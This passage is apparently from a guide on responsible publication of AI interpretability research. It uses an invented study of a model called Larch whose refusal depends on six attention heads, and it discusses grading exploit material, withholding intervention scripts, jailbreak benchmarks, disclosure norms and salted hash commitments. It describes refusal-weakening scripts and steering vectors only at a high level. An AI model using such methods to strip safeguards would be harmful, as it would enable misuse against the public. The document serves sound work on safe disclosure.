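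| No tools or network access | Run Larch on an isolated machine, able only to return text | Common practice in computer security |
| Restricted storage | Encrypt replies, limit access to named people and log each access | Reported practice in part: Owiredu-Ashley kept outputs in secured research logs |
| Deletion date | Set a date before the first run, after the planned checks | Common practice in data management |
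| Automated grading first | Let a local classifier sort replies before anyone reads them | Reported practice: *A Coin Flip for Safety* did so to save labour |
| Limits on staff exposure | Keep reading sessions short, rotate readers and let anyone opt out | Common practice in content moderation |

To choose the output limit, the team can generate full replies to harmless questions that Larch refuses, note where each refusal begins, and set the limit just beyond the latest of these points. This assumes that refusals begin at similar points for harmless and harmful requests, which the team has to check, as with any proxy. A limit of 128 tokens allows roughly a hundred English words, which can still contain a dangerous detail, so the other precautions remain necessary.

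A local classifier lets the team grade replies on its own machine instead of sending them to another company, as a commercial judge requires. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also reports that submitting harmful requests for grading often led to account suspensions, which can interrupt a study and leave gaps in its data.

On the deletion date, the team can erase the replies and keep their labels, scores and lengths. It must also erase the saved token IDs, because anyone with Larch's tokenizer could convert them back into text. The team decides separately whether to publish any of the remaining records.

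## What counts as exploit material

By the end of its study, the Larch team has a paper, a run record, prompts, scores, scripts and perhaps some saved replies. Only a few of these files could be used to cause harm without further work, and withholding all of them would prevent most outside checks.

Exploit material is anything that lets a recipient obtain harmful behaviour from a model, or harmful content itself, without adding any skill of their own. The definition has to specify how skilled the recipient is, because an expert may need very little material to get the same result. A reasonable choice is someone who can download a model and follow instructions to run a script, but can't design an intervention. A file is exploit material if this person could get Larch to answer dangerous requests using only that file and freely available tools.

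Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this property sufficiency. It ranges from publications that contain everything someone needs to cause harm to those that take a large investment in resources and further knowledge to use. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Exploit material also helps people with hardly any skill.

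### Findings, hazards and vulnerabilities

A mechanism finding is a claim about which parts of a model produce a behaviour, such as the Larch team's claim about six attention heads. It may help someone write a harmful script, but they would still have to write it themselves.

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This is a much wider category, and his list even includes spoilers. Three of his types matter for Larch:

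- A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An altered copy of Larch belongs here.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can work out alone. The claim about the six heads could be one.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing to something potent that is already public. If the team publishes a list of the public harmful prompts that Larch answered, it reveals no new prompts but saves a malicious reader the search.

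Most exploit material is a data hazard, but the list of answered prompts qualifies too, because anyone can copy them.

An exploit is what someone uses against a software vulnerability, which is a weakness in a product. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) cites the definition behind the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, under which a vulnerability is a problem resulting from a weakness that someone can exploit to harm a component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A refusal mechanism fits this definition poorly, because the code may contain no errors and Larch may refuse exactly as its developer intended. The paper proposes the term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended purpose and scope, but a refusal mechanism that works isn't a flaw either.

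They also point out that users expect models to make some mistakes. A report of an easy way around a spam filter is much more valuable than a report that the filter missed one email. The reports that help a developer most may therefore be the closest to exploit material.

### Grading the products of a study

The grades below depend on how much work a malicious recipient would still have to do. With a low-grade product, the recipient has to design the intervention. A medium-grade product saves a skilled person some of that work. A high-grade product works as supplied, so it counts as exploit material.

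| Product | What the recipient gets | Usual grade | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Knowledge that some part of the model contributes to refusal | Low | Enough detail to serve as a recipe |
| Aggregate statistics | Refusal rates, effect sizes, overlaps | Low | Groups so small that they identify single prompts |
| Measurement code | A way to read activations and score refusals | Low | A built-in option to change activations |
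| Proxy prompts | Harmless requests | Low | Labelling errors that let harmful prompts in |
| Harmful prompts | Requests that the model may refuse | Medium | Labels that show which ones the model answered |
| Direction vectors | A component for an intervention | Medium | Ready-made code that applies them to a safeguard |
| Intervention code | A procedure for changing refusals | High | Code that works only on a toy model |
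| Harmful outputs | The content itself, with no model needed | High | Content that is vague, wrong or already easy to find |
| Altered weights | A model that already behaves harmfully | High | A harmless trained behaviour, such as hiding a secret word |

The grade measures how easily someone could use a product, not how much harm would follow. A script that makes Larch swear and one that makes it help with chemical weapons may be equally easy to run. A team might reasonably publish the first but withhold even medium-grade material on chemical weapons.

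Products can also be more dangerous in combination. A list of heads and a file of replacement values may each be of little use, but together with a public interpretability library they could be enough to build an exploit. The team should therefore grade its release as a whole, alongside what others have already published.

The checklist question about safeguards can miss the most important products, such as steering vectors and intervention scripts, because its examples are language models, image generators and scraped datasets. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) answers that the question doesn't apply because the paper releases analysis code and its safety probes can't generate text. That is reasonable, since a probe only reads activations. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) studies activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.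 It gives the same answer on the grounds that it releases no new pretrained models or scraped datasets, without mentioning vectors or intervention scripts.

### Hard cases

The hardest case is a vector or short script that both reproduces a result and weakens a safeguard. One example is the script that removes the six heads' contribution. A second team could run it to confirm the causal claim in minutes, but a malicious reader could use it to get a version of Larch that refuses less. No edit to the script can separate the two uses, because the weaker refusal is the result the second team wants to reproduce.

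The script is exploit material regardless of its scientific value. That value matters when the team decides who should receive the script. If the team also considers scientific value when classifying files, it may call a file harmless because it wants to publish it.

File size is a poor guide to risk. If Larch's activations have 4,096 entries, a direction vector takes up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per entry. The saved activations for a thousand harmless prompts can take up gigabytes yet be useless to an attacker.

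Code written to make a model refuse more often can sometimes be made to do the opposite with a trivial change, so the team should grade it by what a recipient could do after that change. The same standard applies to a vector from the copy of Larch that refuses gardening questions. The team can test that vector on dangerous requests by reading first-token probabilities.

Detectors can also help attackers. A company that hosts Larch can use a probe to flag malicious requests, but an attacker could use the same probe to learn which requests it misses. Shevlane and Dafoe illustrate this problem with Grover, a 2019 model built to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat. When Grover's developers filtered its articles with their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the developers retrained the detector on many such articles.

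If the team can't agree on a grade, it can ask a colleague who matches the recipient described in the definition to try to weaken Larch's refusal within a day, using the planned release. If the colleague succeeds, the release contains exploit material. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a public release has many readers and only one of them has to succeed.

### The argument for withholding

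Even if a file is exploit material, it doesn't follow that the team should withhold it. The argument for withholding has four premises:

1. Release would make misuse cheaper than it already is with public tools.
2. The part that the team withholds is what makes it cheaper.
3. Others will not soon rediscover that part.
4. Withholding costs defenders less than it costs attackers.

Critics of the claim that releasing a script makes misuse easier appeal to marginal risk, discussed earlier. The claim fails if a copy of Larch with weakened refusal is already online, because another script then saves attackers almost no effort. The team has to check whether this is true of its own model. If an expert needs two days to weaken Larch's refusal with public tools, and the script lets a novice do it in ten minutes, the script makes misuse much easier even though misuse was already possible.

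Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard the argument that a publication adds little to the existing literature. They also reject the argument that another group will soon publish the same result. They tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is convincing for future papers, since otherwise every team could justify publishing by saying that another team soon would. Withholding a new script can't recall tools that are already public, so the reasoning is less convincing for those.

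The strongest objection to withholding the script is that a competent reader can rebuild it from the paper, so withholding it would mostly inconvenience honest researchers. The usual reply is that many people who might misuse a script couldn't write one. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that code matters most to less capable actors, but warn that a paper without code often leads others to produce tools that are easier to use. For Larch, the objection gets stronger as the documentation improves, because each detail that helps a second team rebuild the experiment also helps an attacker. Withholding only the script achieves little if the run record is enough to reconstruct it.

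Experience with GPT-2 casts doubt on the premise about rediscovery. In 2019, OpenAI delayed releasing the larger versions of the model for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then published their own replication, partly to show that the delay was futile. Rediscovery should be easier with Larch, because anyone can download the weights and apply standard methods. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that researchers should consider all potential wrongdoers, not only the most capable. A government may employ people who could repeat the work, but most criminals don't. Recreating code from a paper is also easier than having the original idea. The premise is therefore plausible for a new kind of intervention, but weak when a team applies a published method to another model.

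Finally, withholding exploit material may hurt defenders, who need examples to build protections. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) using only a few examples. But developers can receive those examples privately. The paper favours keeping full prompts and harmful outputs confidential while allowing a high-level public account after a fix or a reasonable waiting period.

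This reply assumes that the team knows who the defenders are and can reach them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, found that 36 per cent of 264 AI vendors offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. For an open-weight model, the defenders also include companies that run their own modified copies, and the developer may not know these companies exist.

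Withholding material also gives defenders nothing they can use. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Half released their code or prompts, and 41 per cent of these described some countermeasure, even if only general advice, compared with 26 per cent of the papers that withheld both. The gap is only four papers and could be due to chance, but there is no sign here that researchers who withhold material make up for it with more advice to defenders.

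Secrecy can even increase interest in the material. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. The Larch team would therefore do better to describe a missing script neutrally than to announce that it is too dangerous to release.

### Why software norms may not transfer

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publishing a software vulnerability after a private warning often improves security because programmers can write a patch within weeks, the patch fully solves the problem, and it reaches users automatically. Attackers are also fairly likely to find the vulnerability themselves, so secrecy offers limited protection.

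They contrast this with a 2003 paper on master-key locks, which many offices and hotels use. Its author, who had a background in computer security, showed how to use an ordinary key to one door to work out the key that opens every door. Locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete fix was to replace the locks in each building.

| Problem | Possible remedy | Who has to apply it |
|---|---|---|
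| Vulnerability in installed software | A patch, often within weeks | The users at risk, often automatically |
| Unsafe behaviour in a hosted model | Retraining or better filters | The company, once for all users |
| Weakness in master-key locks | A different lock system | The owner of each building |
| Weak refusal in downloaded weights | A new version of the model | Everyone with a copy, including those who want to misuse it |

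In the first three cases, the person who applies the remedy wants to prevent the harm. With downloaded weights, however, an attacker can keep the old version. The usual reason for a temporary embargo, that the details become much less dangerous once most users have installed the fix, therefore does not apply. A script for one revision of Larch becomes less dangerous only if people lose interest in that revision, for example because more capable models with fewer safeguards are available. If the Larch team adopts a three-month embargo, it should be able to say what will have changed by the end of it.

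Even well-meaning users don't always act on warnings. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports a gap between security advisories about shared model files and what developers do when they build those models into applications. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, says that guidance on reporting must now account for modified open-weight models that nobody controls.

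Defences against existing copies therefore have to lie outside the model. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, and nobody can patch that habit. Knowledge of how a technology works doesn't always help with defence either. Their example is a centrifuge blueprint, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Similarly, knowing about Larch's six heads won't help a bank recognise fraudulent letters written with an altered copy. That knowledge could still help the developer improve the next version, which companies that host Larch could then adopt.

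Software disclosure norms suit hosted models better than open ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house for jailbreak reports, like the centre that has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute also see a use for disclosure programmes.

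Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does. They wrote before today's chat models existed and left out the benefits of publication that don't concern security, such as scientific progress. Their analysis is a good reason not to assume that openness helps defenders, but it isn't enough to decide whether a particular paper should be published.

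### Whether to publish interpretability research at all

Some researchers also worry that a better understanding of neural networks will help companies build more capable AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. This concern is separate from exploit material because it applies even to research that gives an attacker nothing to use.

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, see no general answer to that question. They recommend publishing work widely if it has little potential to increase capabilities, and initially sharing other work only with a few trusted people and organisations. They found very few capability gains that had depended on interpretability. But they suspect that the most useful tools for safety will also be the most useful for capabilities, so there may have been few gains so far only because the tools are still weak.

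One disputed example is H3, a language-model architecture whose designers drew on research into the circuit that continues repeated text. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* predicts that H3 itself will have little effect on the pace of AI development, but concludes that most good interpretability research should not be published. A reply to the case study argues that H3 should hardly change anyone's view. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, credits the study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models and wants more work of this kind. Because Potts welcomes improvements that others consider a risk, better evidence about the effects of interpretability wouldn't resolve the whole dispute.

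In the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, defenders of openness argue that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so publication helps the smaller field more. They add that interpretability tools, like other software, improve when thousands of people use them and report faults. The main counterargument is that anyone who understood a network well enough to make it safe would also know how to make it more capable. This may be true of a complete understanding, but we can infer little from it about understanding a single circuit in an existing model.

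Nate Soares, who contributed an opinion to the post, would prefer a large community that shares research internally but not with outsiders. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he says that he wants to keep discussing the reasons for secrecy, though he leaves open whether they justify it. It is unclear how such a community would work. When a commenter asked another supporter of restricted sharing how several organisations could do this, the supporter could suggest nothing better than keeping results within one research group.

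Stephen Casper, another contributor, suggests that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. Neel Nanda gives similar advice about research that could directly cause harm. Their advice makes most sense when the finding itself is dangerous. In the Larch study, the main danger comes from the script, which the team can leave out when publishing the finding. The finding is also of little use to capability researchers, so this dispute gives the team hardly any reason to keep it secret.

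### Secret, private and public projects

Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment, published an internal policy that classifies projects as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss a private project with specified groups, such as another research organisation, and a public project with anyone. The policy covers only information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, not material that helps people misuse existing models.

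Each secret or private project has an access document that records who knows about it and which details they may share more widely. One coordinator knows about every such project. Anyone can ask to start a project as secret, and the coordinator normally has to agree. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree.

Conjecture keeps the lists short because the chance of a leak rises quickly with the number of people. If each of n people independently keeps a secret with probability p, the probability that all of them keep it is

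P = pⁿ.

For 30 people, this is 74 per cent if p is 0.99, but 21 per cent if p is 0.95. For four people, it is 81 per cent if p is 0.95.

The Larch team could adopt the access list, the coordinator and the rule that everyone must agree before a file becomes public. However, Conjecture classifies whole projects or code repositories because individual ideas are hard to track. The Larch team would have to classify files individually, since it can publish its claim while keeping its script secret.

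Conjecture also advises staff that it is usually safer to avoid implying that secret information exists, but that they should admit to following a secrecy policy if asked directly. This advice doesn't suit a scientific paper, because readers who don't know that a script is missing can't judge how much of the evidence they can check.

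## Publishing a finding while withholding part of the evidence

After grading its files, the Larch team can publish its claim without the script that weakens refusal. Readers then have to take some of the evidence on trust. The amount depends on how the team withholds evidence, and the team can combine several of the methods below.

| Method | What a reader can still check | What a reader must take on trust |
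|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Whether the totals are consistent and support the claim | The prompts, labels and calculations behind them |
| Redaction | Everything the team left in | That the missing parts agree with the rest |
| Harmless parallel dataset | The measurement code and the result on harmless prompts | That harmful prompts give a similar result |
| Access on request | Everything, if the team agrees | The withheld part, if it refuses or never replies |
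| Tiered access under agreement | The open tier, and the restricted tier after signing | The restricted tier, for anyone who can't sign |
| Delayed release | The withheld part, but only after the delay | The withheld part until then |
| Notice to the developer | Any public confirmation by the developer | That the developer tested the finding fairly |
| Replication by a vetted outside team | The outside team's report | That team's competence and independence |

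Publishing more than one version of an aggregate can reveal a single result. Suppose the Larch team reports that Larch answered 15 of 200 harmful prompts from a public set. The team later removes one prompt as a duplicate, names it, and corrects the figure to 14 of 199. Anyone can then work out that Larch answered the removed prompt.

Redaction fails in a similar way if readers can recover the missing item from the rest of the release. The team might remove the index numbers of the six heads from its run record but leave in their activations on ten harmless prompts as reference values for testing a second team's set-up. A reader could run those prompts, compare the outputs of all 1,024 heads with the published values, and identify the six. The reference values should therefore come from the residual stream.

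If a team publishes a harmless parallel dataset, readers only have to take a specific number on trust. In the proxy check described earlier, the refusal score rose by 2.2 on harmless questions and by 2.0 on harmful prompts. If the team publishes only the harmless questions, readers can't check the 2.0 increase themselves and have to rely on the team's report of it.

Partnership on AI, a multistakeholder organisation that has issued recommendations on responsible publication, describes several kinds of delay. Researchers can wait until protections are in place, release weaker versions first, announce a fixed release date, or wait for an event such as a similar publication by another group. Waiting for protections makes little sense for downloaded weights, because nobody can repair them. Waiting for an event suits the Larch script better, because the script adds less risk once an equivalent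 one is public.

Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, develop this idea for companies that build advanced AI. Researchers would store a finding in a private, time-stamped repository, with a short statement of why they withheld it. They would publish the finding and the statement once another team published something sufficiently similar, and could also choose to publish them after a set time. Deciding what is similar enough is difficult. If another team releases a crude script that works on a tenth of requests, publishing a better one in response would still make misuse easier.

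### Three schemes from 2026

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark tests how well models withstand known jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026) publishes an overall grade for each of eight open-weight models and a measure of how much each model's safety drops under attack. For each type of harm and each class of attack, it publishes only results pooled across the eight models. It also describes the grading rules and gives the automated grader's error rates. It withholds the attack prompts, the code that produces them, and details of the grader such as its component models and thresholds. MLCommons keeps the full record for authorised auditors and researchers.

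Secrecy also protects the measurement here. If developers could train on the prompts, their scores might rise without their models becoming any safer.

Because publication can't be undone, Maple and colleagues treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They still saw reasons to publish more, since child-safety experts told them that results for individual models on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to it. The benchmark withholds these results for now because MLCommons requires margins of error before publishing results this sensitive, and it can't yet calculate them properly. The benchmark's grader exceeds its target error rate, and each type of harm has only 24 original prompts. With 24 independent prompts and a rate near 50 per cent, sampling alone gives a margin of about 20 percentage points either way. An inaccurate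 result about a named model could mislead the people it was meant to help, which is a good reason to withhold it even when the content itself is safe.

*BioRefusalAudit* divides its 75 prompts into three tiers. The 53 prompts on benign and dual-use biology are public under a Creative Commons licence. The other 22, which are closer to hazardous topics, are available only to people who sign the attestation mentioned earlier. The attestation is tied to the Hippocratic License, which also covers the code and forbids uses that violate human rights, including use in weapons systems. Unlike common open-source licences, it gives the author grounds for a civil claim against someone who misuses the material. That may deter a researcher with a reputation to lose, but the author can only sue someone who has been identified, and a licence is unlikely to deter someone planning a serious crime.

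The paper also describes a public dashboard with scores and a label for each of the 75 prompts. If the dashboard shows the wording of the 22 restricted prompts, the attestation does not protect them. If it omits the wording, it still publishes results for each prompt, which anyone who obtained the wording could use.

In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley withholds the prompts that got past the models' safeguards, but invites researchers who want to replicate the study to ask for them. He also withholds two of the five test objectives and offers summaries to "verified AI safety researchers". The paper doesn't explain who verifies them or how. He didn't notify any of the three companies whose models he tested, reasoning that the techniques were already widely known.

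The paper is less clear about what happened to the models' replies. It lists conversation logs among its public materials, but its ethics section says that the generated content stayed in secured logs and was not distributed. The public logs may omit the replies, and an itemised list of files would have settled the question.

### Whether "on request" works

None of the three papers shows that a stranger who asks for the evidence will get it. *BioRefusalAudit* and *ADVERSA* don't report how many requests were received or granted, and could hardly do so in the same papers that announce the offer. Maple and colleagues mention one completed review, in which a member organisation of MLCommons examined how the benchmark implements its attacks. That goes further than an offer of access, but a member organisation isn't fully independent, and a review of the attacks doesn't check the human labels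 or the scores.

Such offers can fail even when authors act in good faith, because authors change jobs, lose files, or have no time to find out who is asking. If an offer has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing each year, the chance that it still stands after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Anyone with a copy of Larch's weights, however, could still run the experiment.

Authors also have to decide whom to trust with the withheld evidence. Partnership on AI notes that anyone can claim to be a researcher, so checking these claims takes resources and can lead to accusations of gatekeeping. It also warns that a company could use responsible publication as a pretext for protecting its intellectual property. In both cases, the person who decides on access may have a stake in the decision, and an author has little reason to grant access to a critic.

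The Larch team can make its offer testable. It can name an office instead of a person to handle requests, publish its criteria for granting them, promise a reply within a fixed time, and let someone outside the team hear appeals. The office can also publish how many requests it received, granted and refused each year. If it received twelve requests and answered two, readers would know to treat the files as withheld.

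### Proving that a hidden file has not changed

In the seventeenth century, the physicist Robert Hooke wanted credit for his law of springs before he was ready to publish it. As Wasil and colleagues recount, he printed the anagram "ceiiinosssttuv", which can be rearranged as "ut tensio, sic vis" ("as the extension, so the force"). The anagram committed Hooke to his answer without stating it, but it had two weaknesses. A modern computer could list all of the roughly 1.2 billion arrangements of its 14 letters, and the letters might also spell another sentence, which would have let Hooke change his answer.

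A cryptographic hash function H does the same job better. It turns a file of any length into a short code, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The Larch team can publish the hash with its paper. An auditor who later receives the file computes the hash again, and if the two match, the file is the one the team had when it published.

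The eight-character checksum in the run record is too short to show that a team hasn't altered a withheld file. It has about 4.3 billion possible values, which is enough to reveal a damaged download. But a dishonest team could alter the file and then vary something trivial, such as the spacing, until the checksum matched the original.

A full-length hash can still give away a secret that is easy to guess. Suppose the paper says that the six heads lie in four middle layers with 32 heads each. There are then 128 candidates, and the number of possible sets of six is

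128! / (6! · 122!) = 5,423,611,200.

A single graphics processor can hash all of these in seconds and find the match. Short prompts have the same weakness, because someone can hash every prompt in the public benchmarks and compare the results.

The solution is to add a salt, which is a long random number s, to the secret m before hashing:

c = H(s ‖ m),

where ‖ means that one follows directly after the other. The team publishes c and keeps s and m to itself. To test a guess, an outsider would now also need the salt, and a salt of 128 bits has about 3.4 · 10³⁸ possible values. When the team discloses m, it discloses s too, so that anyone can recompute c. Each prompt needs its own salt. Otherwise, disclosing one prompt would reveal the salt for all the others.

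Separate hashes for each prompt also allow a partial audit. The team commits to all 200 harmful prompts and their labels, and an auditor then picks some at random to inspect. If ten prompts have wrong labels, a sample of 20 has a 66 per cent chance of including at least one, and a sample of 50 has a 95 per cent chance. The auditor has to choose the sample, and must do so after the team has published the hashes.

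Withholding the head numbers makes a better replication possible. An outside team that doesn't know them can search the four layers itself and publish the six heads it finds. The Larch team then discloses its own list and salt. If the outside team had picked its heads at random, the chance of matching at least four of the Larch team's six would be about 1 in 49,000.

A valid hash doesn't show that a file is any good, since two hundred badly chosen prompts with wrong labels can be hashed just as well as two hundred excellent ones. It also doesn't prove that the team used the file in its experiment. To confirm that, someone has to rerun the experiment with the file and get the published result. A team could also commit to several versions and later disclose only the most convenient one, so it should register a single hash before the main run.

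### What conferences require

In its handbook, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) expects authors to provide enough information to reproduce their results, but they can describe their code instead of releasing it. Authors also have to complete a checklist on reproducibility, ethics and social impact. For models with a high risk of misuse, the conference's code of ethics calls for safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. Authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner, although many AI vendors have none, as noted earlier.

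Reviewers must keep submitted code confidential and use it only for the review, so a team can show them a script that it won't publish, but copies will then be on several private computers. For papers about datasets and evaluations, NeurIPS lets reviewers know who the authors are if the data are on an institution's platform that restricts access for ethical reasons. In 2026, NeurIPS required datasets and code on the same day as the paper, so a team needed its access system to work before review began.

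The 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer-security conference, had stricter rules. Its *Ethics and open science policy* required authors to share their datasets, scripts and source code publicly and permanently. USENIX would reject a paper that didn't comply, even if reviewers had already accepted it. It allowed exceptions for licences, confidentiality agreements and ethical concerns, and gave interview transcripts and zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) as examples. Authors had to explain any exception in an appendix and still share everything else. In its 2027 call for papers, USENIX (2026) again mentions appendices on ethics and open science, and says organisers may reject papers on ethical grounds.

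A paper can therefore fail for sharing too little or too much. Partnership on AI describes a team that withholds its training data for safety reasons and loses its place at a conference that requires all data to be public. In another of its scenarios, researchers discover a risk halfway through a project, but their funding depends on publishing everything. The exceptions at USENIX Security reduce the risk of failing for sharing too little, though USENIX gives source code as an example of what authors can still share when their data are confidential. In the Larch team's case, much of the data is harmless and the code is the most dangerous part.

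Timing can also cause problems. IEEE's *USENIX Security 2026* announced that authors could request an embargo on their papers, but that all embargoed papers would come out on 12 August, the first day of the conference. For downloaded weights, a fixed date has the same drawback as any other embargo.

The Larch team could submit a version of its script that runs only on a tiny model trained to refuse questions about gardening. Reviewers could then check the code's logic but not the result for Larch. USENIX advises authors who are in doubt to contact the organisers beforehand, and the team should do so before spending weeks on a substitute the organisers may not accept.

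### Review that continues after publication

Even thorough reviewers can't anticipate what will be discovered about a paper's methods after publication. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform on which researchers would keep reviewing findings in mechanistic interpretability. They could post work that is too small for a paper, such as a failed replication, a missing control or a comment on a single graph. Researchers already share such results, but in forum posts, chat servers and social media threads, where newcomers rarely find them.

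Users of the platform would also develop shared guidelines. One user might propose that every circuit study include a certain test, and others would argue for or against it with evidence from experiments on the platform. Guidelines with enough expert support could inform professional audits, but would remain open to revision. Biologists already have a similar standard, MIAME, which sets the minimum that researchers must report about experiments measuring gene activity.

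Finally, the platform would track what each claim depends on, down to individual assumptions and graphs. For example, the Larch team's causal claim depends partly on the team's list of stock apologies. If someone showed that the list counts sympathetic answers as refusals, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert everyone who follows it. For a study with restricted files, the record could also show which evidence is public, which evidence an outside team has checked, and which evidence nobody has checked.

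Lan and colleagues suggest scoring claims by the strength of their assumptions, with AI agents tracing long chains of assumptions and people verifying the results. For example, if a claim needs three independent assumptions and each has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. But the 90 per cent figures would themselves be judgements, and assumptions about one experiment are seldom independent, so Lan and colleagues treat such scores as suggestions. They also acknowledge that the platform's value depends on a community of users, which it doesn't have yet. Checking other people's work earns little credit, so they propose public profiles listing each person's reviews and replications.

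Guidelines can also create false confidence. Lan and colleagues warn that a study may seem rigorous because it passed a checklist, and want guidelines to be only one part of an evaluation. Wasil and colleagues raise the same concern about questionnaires on catastrophic risk, which researchers may fill in as a formality or use to justify a decision they already made. They recommend questionnaires anyway, because checklists have helped surgical teams notice risks and reduce fatal complications, especially in hospitals that take safety seriously.

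A team can truthfully tick "materials available on request" on the checklist and then ignore every request. An empty answer would be harder to give if the team had to report how many requests it had granted, or which outside group had rerun the experiment and what that group found.

### A release statement for Larch

The invented statement below covers the study of Larch-8B-Chat, revision 4e1c9a7. It describes missing files neutrally and gives a reason for each decision.

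| Item | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, effect sizes, stability results and the four layers searched | Public | Readers need them to judge the finding, and they contain no working procedure |
| Run record without the head numbers | Public | It lets others set up the experiment; its reference values come from the residual stream |
| Harmless prompts, with replies and scores | Public | The team has read all of them and found nothing harmful |
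| Measurement code | Public | It reads activations but can't change them |
| Sources of the harmful prompts and number excluded at each step | Public | They don't show which requests Larch answered |
| Salted hash of every restricted file | Public | Auditors can confirm that the files have not changed |
| Harmful prompts and the result for each | Restricted | Together they identify the requests that Larch answered |
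| Numbers of the six heads | Restricted | With the method in the paper, they would make the script easy to rebuild |
| Intervention scripts | Restricted | They weaken refusal, or would after a trivial change |
| Activations on harmful prompts, and direction vectors | Restricted | A reader could compute the vectors from the activations |
| Replies to harmful prompts, including token numbers | Destroyed | Some contained harmful details; an outside team first regraded a random sample |
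| Temporary copies of Larch with weakened refusal | Destroyed | Anyone could have used them; approved teams can recreate them with the scripts |

The university's research office handles requests for restricted files and replies within 30 days. Applicants state their institution and purpose, and agree to keep the files on a secured machine, share them with no one, and delete them after the check. A panel of three, including one member from outside the university, decides each case. The office publishes the number of requests and decisions every January. The panel reviews the restrictions once a year and whenever someone else publishes an equivalent script.

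The statement also describes how far others have checked each claim. Anyone can reproduce the measurements on harmless prompts. The evidence that the six heads can cause refusals comes from restricted scripts. One outside team, chosen by the research office, has run these scripts and got the same result. That team has not yet tested whether refusal depends on the heads, so readers must rely on the Larch team's own report for that claim.
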